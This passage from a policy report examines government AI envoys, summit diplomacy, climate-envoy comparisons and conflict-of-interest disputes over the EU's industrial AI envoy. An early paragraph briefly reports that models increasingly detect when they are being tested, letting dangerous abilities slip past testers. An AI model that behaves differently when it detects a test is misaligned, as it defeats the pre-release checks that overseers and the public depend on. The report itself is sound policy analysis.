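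Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and write that it found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Bengio and Clare's group found that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so testers can miss a dangerous ability even with the developer's full co-operation.

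Three years on, testing before release does happen, but a single request from Washington can suspend it. Clifford had warned MPs that the companies could withdraw, but not that one of the governments at Bletchley might ask them to. Better drafting there would hardly have prevented this, since that would have taken a binding agreement or a law, and the governments were not ready for either. The institute's staff and its own contracts with developers have done more to keep the practice going than the statement of November 2023.

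### The summits themselves

In Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered Geneva as host of the 2027 summit and said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Switzerland has also gone back to appointing one prominent person, Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. She is the government's delegate for the summit and directs it overall, while a ministry leads the preparations on a budget of nearly six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

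Clifford wanted the meetings to keep checking earlier promises on safety. They have continued, but none of the later hosts made a public check of the Bletchley promises the centre of its summit. Safety has also become a smaller part of the agenda. It was the whole subject at Bletchley and one of three themes in Seoul, alongside innovation and inclusivity. In Paris it was part of one theme out of five, and in Delhi it shared one heading out of seven. Geneva may partly reverse this, because trustworthy and safe use of AI is one of its two priorities.

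Britain can take credit for finding hosts for the next two summits before its own had closed, and its representatives helped. India and Switzerland later volunteered to host for their own reasons.

### Which claims of credit hold up

Clifford and Black's best-supported claim is that they led the negotiations that produced a text 28 governments could sign, about eight weeks after formal talks began. The government had publicly given them that task in August, before the outcome was known. Bouverot has an equally good claim to the foundation and the environmental coalition that came out of Paris. She told French deputies to expect both, both appeared within days, and both still existed in 2026, although other people ran them and the foundation was slow to start spending. Philip Thigo's claim to Kenya's seat in the network of institutes is also solid, because his office made the country eligible.

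Clifford's work with Chinese officials plausibly helped secure China's signature. He was directly involved, the result surprised outsiders, and China did not sign the next summit's text. But China signed in Paris and Delhi without him, and it may have wanted a place at Bletchley badly enough to sign regardless of what he did. His industry contacts may also have helped bring more companies into the testing plan. However, seven of the nine had already made safety promises to the White House, so recruiting nine companies probably took less persuasion than it might seem.

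Little evidence supports crediting any envoy with the survival of the scientific report or of testing before release, since both have depended on permanent staff. The large number of signatures in Paris is also weak evidence that Bouverot's diplomacy was effective, because India collected more a year later through a ministry. The dates contradict the claim that Thigo played a key role in the UN resolution of March 2024, at least as an envoy.

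## What do envoys in climate and other fields show?

Four summits are too few to show how much difference an AI envoy makes, but governments have sent envoys on other subjects for much longer. In the United States, Congress, diplomats and a few scholars have argued for decades about whether such envoys are worth having. Climate change is the closest parallel to AI, because a climate agreement can achieve little without the United States and China, and the climate envoys had to deal with both.

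### The American argument over numbers

American administrations have found it hard to do without envoys. Many people thought Bill Clinton had appointed too many. George W. Bush's administration said it would avoid them, but by the end it had as many as Clinton's, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Counts of special envoys vary because presidents leave posts empty without abolishing them and some lists include ambassadors-at-large and coordinators. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, Naland's *U.S. Special Envoys* (2011), an opinion article in The Hill and Ballotpedia's *Special envoys by administration*.

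| Date | President | Number | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Obama | 24 | Posts on the State Department's website | Naland |
| August 2017 | Trump, first term | 66 | Posts in a reorganisation plan, many of them vacant | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2023 | Biden | 55 | 41 filled posts and 14 vacant ones | The Hill |
| 2021 to 2025 | Biden | 47 | Appointments over the whole term | Ballotpedia |
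| January 2026 | Trump, second term | 10 | Appointments in the first year | Ballotpedia |

Envoys can still have important roles despite the last figure. Trump has relied on Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner for negotiations over Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, with few results so far, according to The Spectator Australia.

Critics usually complain that envoys duplicate the work of embassies and of the State Department's bureaus, its permanent offices for regions and subjects. A foreign official may not know whether to deal with the envoy, the ambassador or the assistant secretary for the region. Envoys also compete with the bureaus for money and may leave them the routine work. In Government Executive's *State Department Special Envoys Are Resurrected Under Pompeo* (2018), Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador who headed the Academy of Diplomacy, objected mainly to the many envoys for broad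 subjects and accepted that some crises needed an envoy. By that standard, an envoy for a single AI summit is easier to defend than an envoy for AI in general.

Congress complains about the number of special envoys, but pressure from Congress helped bring about nearly every appointment that Lyman and Beecroft examined. At a Senate hearing in July 2017, the Republican chairman, Bob Corker, said that envoys "do more harm than good". The senior Democrat, Benjamin Cardin, agreed that there were too many, but doubted that some issues would get attention without an envoy.

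The following month Rex Tillerson, Trump's first secretary of state, sent Corker a letter (State Department, 2017) with a plan to keep 30 of the 66 posts, move 21 into bureaus, abolish nine, merge five with existing jobs and transfer one to the aid agency USAID. Some posts no longer served a purpose, such as the envoy for talks with North Korea, which had stopped in 2008. The plan also removed the title of climate envoy and moved its seven positions and $761,000 to the bureau for oceans, environment and science.

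Tillerson's cuts to envoy posts did not last. Mike Pompeo, who replaced him in spring 2018, had appointed five envoys by October. Three covered North Korea, Afghanistan and Syria, all areas where Tillerson had just proposed removing the envoy.

Congress then tried to control the appointments themselves. A law of December 2021, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, applies to envoys appointed at the State Department from 3 January 2023. Those who exercise "significant authority" under American law need Senate confirmation. The president can fill such a post without confirmation for 180 days, and renew the appointment once for up to 180 more, if the administration explains its reasons to Congress. Other envoys only require notice to Congress at least 15 days before the appointment. Posts that another statute expressly requires are exempt.

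*An Important Development in the Law of Diplomatic Appointments* (Scoville, 2022) describes the law as the first to make confirmation a general condition for envoys, but notes that it has no means of enforcement. It also covers only the State Department, so a president could run the same diplomacy from the White House. The department opened its technology envoy's office on the day the rule took effect, and Seth Center ran it as deputy envoy. The rule may explain why he never held the full title.

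### Few studies measure results

Naland conducted anonymous interviews with nine serving and three former American envoys in 2010 and 2011. Their staffs ranged from one person to 30. Several could get meetings with heads of state or foreign ministers who would not normally see an assistant secretary, and most of the serving envoys described their work as building coalitions. None of the serving envoys reported policy conflicts with the bureaus, but several former envoys did. One had spent three to four weeks arguing with a bureau over his mission statement, and concluded that such a statement was useless if the assistant secretary did not want him there. Naland interviewed nobody who had worked or negotiated with the envoys, so the study is better evidence of their views than of their results.

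Biden's former senior director for African affairs gave a less flattering account of envoys in Post-Strategy's *On Envoys*. The former director had recommended an envoy for the Horn of Africa in 2021, on five conditions: access to power, good relations with the State Department and USAID, control of the policy, enough staff, and control over money. None of the four envoys Biden then appointed for the Horn and Sudan consistently had all five. They rarely had more than four staff, whereas Princeton Lyman had supervised more than 20 as envoy to Sudan and South Sudan. *On Envoys* also acknowledges that the administration had used these appointments as an easy response to political pressure. Even so, one of the four, Mike Hammer, helped bring about a ceasefire in Ethiopia.

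Dudley (2023), in *The Use of U.S. Diplomatic Foreign Policy for Conflict Resolution*, combined a survey of academic experts, a new dataset on American involvement in peace processes and experiments on public opinion. She found that presidents used envoys partly to claim credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. But her evidence that envoys can work comes from comparing cases and from a close study of George Mitchell, the American envoy to Northern Ireland. These cases can show how an envoy succeeds, but there are too few to show how often envoys do.

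The most rigorous research is about ambassadors. In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) studied what happens when American ambassadors leave. The State Department normally moves them after three years, whether relations are good or bad, so Malis could separate the effect of a departure from its possible political causes. Between 1960 and 2014, a change of ambassador reduced American exports to the host country and raised the risk of a military dispute with it. The effect came mainly from the departures of career diplomats, not political appointees.

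In a later paper, Malis and Thrall (2025) compared the experience of embassy staff with more than 5,000 agreements between the United States and other countries. Embassies with more capable staff pursued more co-operation while the president was busy with re-election.

Both studies bear on the choice between an envoy and an embassy, though neither measured envoys. If exports fall when one ambassador leaves, individual diplomats matter, as supporters of envoys believe. But a temporary envoy will eventually leave, and an envoy who depends on the leader's attention will probably be weakest during an election campaign.

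### Todd Stern and the announcement of 2014

Hillary Clinton chose Todd Stern as special envoy for climate change at the start of 2009, ten months before a conference in Copenhagen where many governments hoped to agree on a new treaty. In *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University interview, he said he thought she wanted an envoy partly because Senate confirmation would have taken too long.

That February Clinton took Stern to Beijing and placed him high in the seating order. Stern recalled that Chinese officials were asking whether he spoke with authority or whether someone would overrule him, and the seating helped show them that he had authority. Lyman and Beecroft described a secretary of state who did the opposite, leaving an envoy outside the room and ruining his standing.

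Access did not bring quick results. After early talks with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, Stern told reporters that there had been no breakthroughs, according to a transcript published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The Copenhagen conference ended in a confrontation between rich and poor countries. But Stern and Xie kept meeting at climate conferences, and by 2014 they had known each other for five years.

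The fullest account of what happened next is *How a deal was sealed*, by Goodell, a journalist who travelled with the American delegation that summer. In February 2014 Stern called Xie from Seoul to ask whether China might agree to a joint public statement on climate, and Xie was interested. A few days later John Kerry, by then secretary of state, raised the idea with President Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders, who were polite but not eager. In March Barack Obama wrote to Xi to press for it.

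In June the American environmental regulator announced a plan to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30% by 2030. The plan gave Stern something to offer that did not depend on Congress, which would not pass a climate law. That summer he went to Beijing with the energy secretary and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. They spent a full day with Chinese officials discussing what different levels of cuts would cost. The Chinese side thought a deal was possible, but not until 2015.

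Obama sent Xi a second letter in early September. Later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told Obama in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead. The Chinese negotiators did not present figures until the last week of October. China would stop its carbon emissions from rising by 2030, and the United States would cut its own by 26 to 28% by 2025. The Americans wanted China to set an earlier date, but the Communist Party's top leaders had already approved 2030.

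The negotiators settled the remaining points the day before a regional summit in Beijing. China agreed to publish its internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources and to try to peak its emissions early. In return, the text kept a distinction between the duties of rich and developing countries. Obama and Xi announced the deal on 12 November.

Stern's relationship with Xie let both governments explore the idea in private, with little harm done if it failed. But Obama's letters moved the talks forward when officials had gone as far as they could, and Xi made the final decision. Podesta also did much of the negotiating. He had been Stern's boss in Bill Clinton's White House, so Stern had an old friend close to Obama.

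Because the talks were secret, the announcement surprised almost everyone who followed climate policy. A participant interviewed for the podcast *Cooler Relations (II)* called it the single most important event on the way to the Paris Agreement, because other countries began to believe an agreement was possible. The two presidents made two more joint statements over the next two years, which helped the agreement take effect early, according to China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021).

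### Laurence Tubiana and the Paris Agreement

Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister, appointed Laurence Tubiana as his special representative in May 2014, nineteen months before the Paris climate conference. She was a climate policy expert who had founded the research institute IDDRI. Climate Home reported that some people doubted her because she was not a diplomat and had never managed such a large process.

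Fabius took Laurence Tubiana to China the next day, according to the French Consulate in Hong Kong's *2015 Paris climate conference/appointment of Mme Laurence Tubiana* (2014). Her job was to support the French negotiators and bring in others with a stake in the result. IDDRI described the second task as promoting a "positive agenda", in which climate action would also bring growth, jobs and a better quality of life. Anne Bouverot made a similar argument before the 2025 AI summit. But Tubiana used the benefits to win support for an agreement on climate change itself, while the Paris AI statement dealt with safety in three sentences.

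During the negotiations, Fabius left the fine details to teams led by Tubiana and Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN's climate secretariat. They could also consult an informal strategy group that included the economist Nicholas Stern and Manuel Pulgar Vidal, the Peruvian minister who had run the previous year's talks in Lima. Michael Jacobs, a former British adviser who had worked with Tubiana, praised her for listening to delegations.

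She also studied earlier hosts' mistakes. Gulf News' *At Paris climate talks, top French envoy tries to avoid mistakes* describes her choosing soft lamps for the delegates' desks to make them comfortable. A foreign minister would hardly have had time for such a small detail.

Nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Tubiana deserves credit for much of the preparation, but Figueres's staff had far more experience of the process, and the American and Chinese targets had already removed one of the main obstacles.

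### John Kerry's stronger post

In 2021, Joe Biden created a more powerful position for Kerry, special presidential envoy for climate. Kerry had a seat on the National Security Council and told a House committee that he reported directly to the president. The State Department still housed and paid for his office, according to *How a new law could block Kerry's replacement* (Schonhardt, Dumain and Cama, 2024).

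Kerry and Xie, who was still China's climate envoy, agreed on joint statements in April and November 2021. The New York Times' *China and U.S., at Odds on Many Issues, Agree* reported that experts thought the second fell far short of the 2014 deal, in which both countries set new targets. In 2023 they met for four days in Beijing and four more at the Sunnylands estate in California. The resulting statement committed both countries to reducing power generation from coal, oil and gas faster, according to Sunnylands. It was released on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI.

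Kerry had better access to his president than Stern had had, but he achieved less. Relations with China were worse, and tougher targets were probably harder to agree on than the first ones had been. His main achievement was to keep the two countries talking about climate when most other subjects were closed, which is useful but hard to measure.

Kerry and Xie left their posts at about the same time in early 2024. iNFOnews' *Kerry and Xie exit roles that defined generation of climate action* noted that China had named Xie's successor while the future of Kerry's job was still unclear. Republican senators wanted the new confirmation rule to apply to the next envoy, and Democrats had a majority of only 51 to 49. Biden gave the work to Podesta as a White House adviser. Scoville had predicted this as one way around the rule.

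AFSA's list included no climate envoy in February 2026. The direct channel between American and Chinese envoys was gone, but the treaty's yearly conferences continued. Delegates met in Antalya, Turkey, for the thirty-first in November 2026.

### Britain's climate posts

Britain has also gone without a special representative for climate. Rishi Sunak's government left the post empty in 2023, the same year it appointed two representatives for AI. Other governments had no British climate representative to deal with for over a year, until the Labour government appointed Rachel Kyte in 2024.

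In a speech in Antalya on 12 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named Madeleine Alessandri as Britain's first special representative for climate security. She had led the Joint Intelligence Committee, which briefs ministers on threats to the country. Muser Press' *UK appoints 'climate security' envoy, a world first* (2026) reported that Alessandri would work across government and with other countries to understand and prepare for climate threats.

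Cosima Cassel of the think tank E3G said that climate envoys elsewhere often cover security as part of a wider job, and recommended that other governments copy the new post. Greenpeace also welcomed the post, but criticised Burnham for recently approving drilling in a North Sea gas field. Britain also had a climate minister, Katie White, at the conference. Three people now have overlapping tasks, so the American complaint about duplication could soon apply in Britain. But Alessandri's background suits the post's narrower focus on security, and a similar appointment for AI would make sense where the evidence of danger is secret.

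### How far AI resembles climate

The 2014 climate deal between the United States and China suggests that rivals can agree on one danger if each announces its own policy on the same day. The two countries did not sign a treaty or settle their other disputes. Obama's first letter to Xi covered North Korea and the South China Sea as well as climate. A joint announcement on AI could take the same form, with each government stating how it will test its own companies' models.

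Stern also had something to offer, because the power plant rule made the American promise believable. Smog in Chinese cities had already given Xi a reason to act. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the American delegation could not bargain over chips. An AI envoy will have the same trouble until their government has done something at home that the other side values.

Climate diplomacy also shows how leaving out a large country can weaken an agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for developed countries, which Stern said contributed to its failure in the Senate. By the early 2000s, the protocol covered about a quarter of the world's emissions. A group of American allies would start from a better position on AI because most leading developers are American, but it would still leave out the Chinese ones.

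The comparison between climate and AI envoys is weaker on institutions. Stern and Tubiana worked under a 1992 treaty with a permanent secretariat and an annual conference. They did not have to persuade anyone to hold another meeting, and the secretariat would have kept the records if they had failed. The AI summits have no such treaty, so an AI envoy has to build part of the process as well as negotiate within it.

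Climate science was also further advanced. The UN's climate panel had been assessing research since 1988, while the first full edition of its nearest equivalent, the International AI Safety Report, came out only in 2025. Climate negotiators could express a promise as a percentage and a date, but governments have no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. They also missed their own deadline for the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul.

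Stern and Xie's governments could estimate emissions from fuel use without relying on oil companies, and their own experts could work out the cost of cutting those emissions. An AI envoy depends on companies for much of the equivalent information, which gives the companies more influence over what the envoy hears.

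## Who should hold the post, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

AI envoys have to get much of their information from companies, which is one reason leaders choose people from the technology industry. These people may own shares in technology companies or plan to return to the industry. Career diplomats rarely have these conflicts of interest, but they may not notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

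### The case for an outsider

Someone who has worked with technology companies knows what to ask them for. At Clifford's hearing before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Stephen Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the secret questions that government testers put to it. Clifford replied that models did not then retain anything between conversations, but that developers could retrain them on new material. Britain's access agreements barred developers from using the testers' questions in any later version. A negotiator who did not understand how the models worked could easily have left that clause out, although a good technical adviser could have supplied it.

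An envoy will find it harder to rely on other people's contacts. The head of an AI company may take a call from an investor they have known for years but pass a ministry's letter to the company's lawyers. But an investor appointed as envoy may press less hard if they will need that person's goodwill later.

An outsider can start quickly, partly because the rules for choosing one are loose. Bertuzzi reported that Ursula von der Leyen suggested an EU envoy for AI at a meeting of company heads in May 2026, when the job was still undefined. The European Commission, the EU's executive, named an envoy on 3 June.

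Outsiders tend to leave just as quickly. Two days before Clifford left the role, an MP asked whether someone should take it on permanently. Clifford said that was a matter for the department. Emran Mian, the official beside him, said the department still needed to build its own international expertise on AI.

### The case for a career diplomat

A diplomat knows who in another government has to approve a sentence and how to word it so that they can approve it, which is hard to learn in ten weeks. Malis found that American exports suffered mainly when career diplomats left, not when political appointees did. This suggests that professional experience matters, at least in embassies.

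A diplomat also has a state salary that doesn't depend on decisions about testing AI models, but that advantage may not last beyond the posting. Casper Klynge, Denmark's first technology ambassador, left in 2020 to work on Microsoft's relations with European governments. Elizabeth Kelly went from directing the American AI Safety Institute to a job at Anthropic. Such moves are legal and common, but a diplomat who hopes to make one has much the same reason as an investor to be lenient with the companies.

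Britain solved this by appointing one of each. In a pair like Clifford and Black, one person can judge whether a technical promise means anything and the other whether a foreign government will accept it. A pair also makes it practical for one to stay out of a decision in which they have an interest, because the other can still negotiate for the government.

Pairing an investor with a diplomat addresses objections about competence better than it addresses financial conflicts of interest, because the investor still owns the same shares. It can also leave foreign officials unsure whom to contact, as it may have done in August 2023.

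### A Siemens chairman as the EU's envoy

On 3 June 2026 the Commission filled an envoy post that concerns industry rather than safety, but the dispute over the appointment shows in unusual detail how a public body chose an envoy from business and defended the choice. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish executive it chose, was joint head of the German software company SAP from 2010 to 2014. He has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group, since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

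Snabe is to advise von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology, and write a report, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. His subjects include data centres, chips, AI models, cloud services and the use of AI in particular industries. He is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027. In May the Commission also wanted its envoy to represent the EU abroad, but the June announcement mentioned only advice, so despite his title he is closer to a British tsar than to an envoy like Bouverot.

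The European Commission said it chose an outsider because nobody with the same breadth of experience was immediately available on its own staff. It also said that it had checked thoroughly for conflicts of interest before appointing Snabe, and that he would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses.

On 10 June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their appeal, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), lists five business connections, including three that the announcement did not mention.

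| Snabe's position | Connection with his work as envoy | What the Commission announced |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of Siemens' supervisory board | Siemens has large interests in AI and lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act | Not mentioned |
| Board member at C3.ai | It sells AI software to businesses | Suspended during his mandate |
| Adviser to Google Cloud | It sells computing and AI services | Suspended during his mandate |
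| Board member at Bloom Energy | It supplies on-site power for data centres | Not mentioned |
| Board member at Temasek, an investment fund | It holds shares in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Not mentioned |

### The rules and the objections

A member of the European Commission who appoints a special adviser must ensure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the new duties, so the person who wants the adviser also judges whether the adviser is suitable. Article 11 of the EU's Staff Regulations also forbids officials, including special advisers, from dealing with a matter in which they have a personal interest "such as to impair" their independence. Applying that rule requires a judgement about how large an interest has to be before it affects someone's advice.

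The campaign groups argued that no safeguard could make Snabe impartial. They cited US stock market filings showing that he still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million, which he could keep while his board seat was suspended. Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and meets the Commission regularly. Two days later, The Good Lobby (2026) added that appearing independent is valuable in itself, even if every formal safeguard is in place.

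The timing made the Siemens connection more awkward. On 7 May, EU governments and the European Parliament had agreed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and to move AI in factory machinery under separate machinery rules, except where a failure could directly endanger health or safety. The Next Web reported that Germany led the push for the exemption and that Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest to loosen the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the company would now "get to decide" how Europe integrates AI. That overstates Snabe's power as an adviser, since the Commission can ignore his advice, but he could put his case directly to the Commission's president.

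Bertuzzi reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left members of the Parliament, led by the Italian Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish the mandate, the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment. They also asked which decisions he would have to stay out of. They argued that the interests of one established company are not the same as those of European industry, which also includes start-ups, small firms and workers.

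The Commission said it did not regard the Siemens post as a conflict. Its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Bertuzzi that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the adviser was "there for the other side", meaning innovation rather than regulation. When asked about conflicts the day after the appointment, another spokesman, Balázs Ujvári, said there were also specific safeguards for when Snabe left and might return to industry, but he gave no details, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

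Regnier's distinction does not fit the announced mandate, which includes advice on making innovation and EU law work together. The Commission's treatment of the companies is also hard to understand. If advising Google Cloud was incompatible with the job, chairing Siemens, a large industrial company with its own interests in AI law, would seem more so. The Commission may have thought that Siemens' interests matched its own aim of getting European factories to use AI, but the 41 members were questioning that assumption.

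The Commission knew from two earlier cases what questions to expect in June 2026. In 2024, von der Leyen faced a similar row and had to withdraw the appointment of Markus Pieper, a politician from her own party, as envoy for small businesses. In 2015, the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of bad administration, found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about a conflict of interest when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser.

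### What has happened since June

The four groups were still waiting for an answer to their letter when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). One of the campaigners, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, said the appointment "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules. But the inquiry was narrower than that claim, as the Ombudsman was asking the Commission to make up for its failure to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026).

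A European Ombudsman case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns the alleged conflict of interest itself and whether the Commission followed its rules on special advisers. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend a remedy, but cannot dismiss an envoy.

Snabe carried on working. He was due to deliver a conventional report in March 2027 but produced a "blueprint" four months early, telling a press conference in Brussels on 30 November that AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). In the blueprint, he warns that Europe has about 12 to 18 months to gain momentum if it is to lead in the responsible use of industrial AI. He wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030 and to set up a European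 company to design chips.

The blueprint contains ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Snabe picked out six sectors, including health, defence and advanced manufacturing, after consulting companies, policymakers and social partners. The Commission has promised only to review his recommendations.

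Snabe delivered early, which supports the argument that an outsider can work fast. But his recommendations weaken the Commission's defence of him. He calls for simpler rules and, as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) noted, faster certification, so he was evidently advising on regulation as well as innovation. More data centres could also bring business to Bloom Energy, and Siemens sells equipment to manufacturers.

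None of this proves that his investments influenced his advice. The Commission was planning large AI computing centres before it appointed him, and an economist with no shares might have recommended much the same. But readers can judge this only if they know what the Commission examined and which subjects, if any, it told him to avoid. The Commission had not published its assessment when The Next Web covered the appointment.

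### The interests of the other envoys

The same investments would matter more in an AI safety post, because the envoy may have to ask companies to accept tests that delay a product. An industrial envoy mostly asks them to build and buy more AI.

Clifford was open about having a business to return to. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute, he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He said he would help the institute however it asked, as long as this was consistent with his responsibilities to those shareholders.

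Clifford's main interest was public, since the government named his firm, Entrepreneur First, when it appointed him. But nobody could tell from the firm's name which companies it partly owned. When he spoke to MPs, Clifford defended testing rules that applied only to the largest developers. Entrepreneur First backed new companies, so such rules would have cost most of them nothing. The policy was reasonable, but a list of the firm's investments would have helped MPs question him about it.

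Bouverot's post was unpaid, and she had run the mobile phone operators' association about a decade earlier. The most obvious interest in her case was France's, because the government wanted investment and softer rules for Mistral. A declaration of private interests would not reveal that interest, and ethics rules can't prevent it from influencing an envoy, whose job is to promote the policy of the leader who appointed them.

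Martin Tisné, the French envoy for public-interest AI, ran a philanthropic organisation that became a core partner in the foundation he helped to launch. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would be with a company, because the organisation was giving money away, but funders also gain influence over what a foundation does. Philip Thigo seeks technology investment for Kenya and also represents it on AI safety, which can make him reluctant to criticise a possible investor even if he has no money of his own at stake.

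### What five rules would have changed

A published mandate is the easiest safeguard to provide. Snabe's was public in outline, but a fuller text could have specified whether he was to advise on the AI Act, which would have prevented the later argument over what "the other side" meant. A published mandate would have changed little for Clifford, because his task was clear and ended with the summit. Bouverot's title grew from one summit to AI in general, and a new mandate with a list of tasks and an end date would have given people a standard for judging her later work.

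A public declaration of interests would have mattered most for Clifford. Campaigners could find Snabe's shares in C3.ai and Bloom Energy because both companies are listed in the United States, where directors must report their holdings, but there is no comparable public record of investments in private start-ups. A declaration by Snabe would still have been useful if the Commission had published it with the conflict assessment, because critics could have argued about the Commission's reasoning instead of guessing at it.

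Suspending board seats keeps an envoy out of a company's meetings, but it does not end the relationship. Snabe was also a special adviser to the chief executive of C3 AI, which announced his appointment in a press release and said it expected him back afterwards. Stepping aside at Siemens would have answered the strongest objection to him. He might well have refused the job on those terms, since a company of that size can hardly go without a chairman for ten months. The Commission would then have had to decide whether it needed him in particular or only someone with similar knowledge.

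Waiting periods are harder to design. If Britain had barred Clifford from working in AI for a year afterwards, he would probably have turned the job down, because his shareholders wanted him back within weeks. A narrower rule could have let him return to his firm but barred him for six months from lobbying the department or investing in companies he had negotiated with. A similar rule for Snabe could cover contacts with the Commission on behalf of Siemens and C3.ai. Stricter terms would be fairer if governments paid their envoys. Unpaid posts attract people who are wealthy or have another employer, who are also the most likely to have conflicts.

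Parliamentary hearings have so far come too late to affect anyone's selection. Clifford appeared before MPs after his summit, and Bouverot appeared before French deputies five days before hers, almost a year after she took the post. A hearing before Clifford's appointment would have delayed Britain by several weeks, because Parliament was on its summer break in August 2023 and formal talks began in early September. A hearing in his first month would have been a better compromise. Snabe had no summit to prepare, so the European Parliament could have questioned him before he started, with little disruption to his work.

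## When do standing institutions do better than an appointed representative?

Even an envoy with no conflicts of interest eventually leaves, and someone still has to make sure that governments and companies keep their promises. A leader can give that work to a standing institution, which is a ministry, agency or international body with permanent staff, a budget and no planned end date. There are reasonable arguments for using an envoy and for using an institution, and events since 2023 offer some evidence on every step of both arguments.

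### The argument for an envoy

The argument for appointing a person has three premises:

1. Some coalitions have to form quickly.
2. Other governments respond better to someone they know speaks for the leader.
3. Ministries and international bodies move slowly, and few of their officials are known to speak for the leader.

Bletchley supports the claim about speed, because Clifford thought China would have been less willing to sign a few months later. But Sunak had chosen the date himself, and negotiators in a hurry tend to settle for a vague text. Supporters of envoys can reply that AI changes so fast that a slowly negotiated text may be out of date by the time governments sign it. That is a good argument for a first meeting, when governments have not yet agreed to talk, but it is weaker now that they have scheduled meetings on AI in New York in May 2027 and in Geneva that June.

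The envoys whom Lyman and Beecroft interviewed agreed that a known link to the leader matters. But a title does not create that link. Seth Center, for example, ran an envoy's office four steps below the American president. Supporters can answer that presidents should place their envoys closer to them. But a minister whom the leader trusts can speak with the same authority and also take decisions. Britain used a minister, Michelle Donelan, to speak for it at both Bletchley and Seoul.

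The claim that institutions are slow is only partly true. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had worried about relying on the UN's new advisory body for the next summit, because such things "traditionally take a long time". The UN was slower. Bengio's group produced an interim report about six months after ministers agreed to it at Bletchley. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, produced a preliminary report about ten months after the General Assembly approved the panel, and the advisory body had proposed it nearly a year before the approval.

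An institution can move quickly when a leader wants it to. Within about six months of Ian Hogarth taking over the British government's AI taskforce, its researchers had presented work at the Bletchley summit. Appointing an envoy can also be slow. The UN Secretary-General announced in 2018 that he meant to appoint a technology envoy, but the first one did not take office until 2021.

### The argument for an institution

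The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Agreements on AI need years of follow-through, meaning the work that signatories do afterwards to carry them out.
2. That work needs technical staff who remember what earlier negotiators agreed.
3. An appointed person leaves.

The deadline for the Seoul risk thresholds was missed for lack of follow-through. The Delhi declaration, like arguably most summit declarations, set no tasks to follow up, and a government that wants only signatures can do without a new body. A standing body is more useful for testing, which somebody has to repeat for every important model.

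An envoy can borrow technical staff, as Clifford did. In September 2023 the government made him vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, alongside Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), the aim was "to unite the taskforce's work with preparations for the summit". The arrangement served Clifford well but was possible only because the taskforce already existed.

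People leave institutions too, and governments reorganise them. The first director of the American AI Safety Institute went to Anthropic, and in July 2026 Britain announced that it would dissolve the technology department, as Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* noted. But an institution that loses its director keeps its contracts, test results and other staff. Britain's institute has lasted through a change of name and two changes of prime minister, while Center's office lasted less than six months under a new president.

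This argument also assumes that the government knows what the institution will have to do. In August 2023 nobody knew what the Bletchley summit would produce, so a government setting up a permanent agency to carry out the results would have had to guess at its tasks.

A government could sensibly have both an envoy and an institution, since an envoy is mainly useful for reaching an agreement and an institution for keeping it. In practice the two compete for money and attention, and a leader who wants to be seen to act may prefer announcing an envoy to hiring permanent staff, which is less visible.

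### An MP's question about a permanent post

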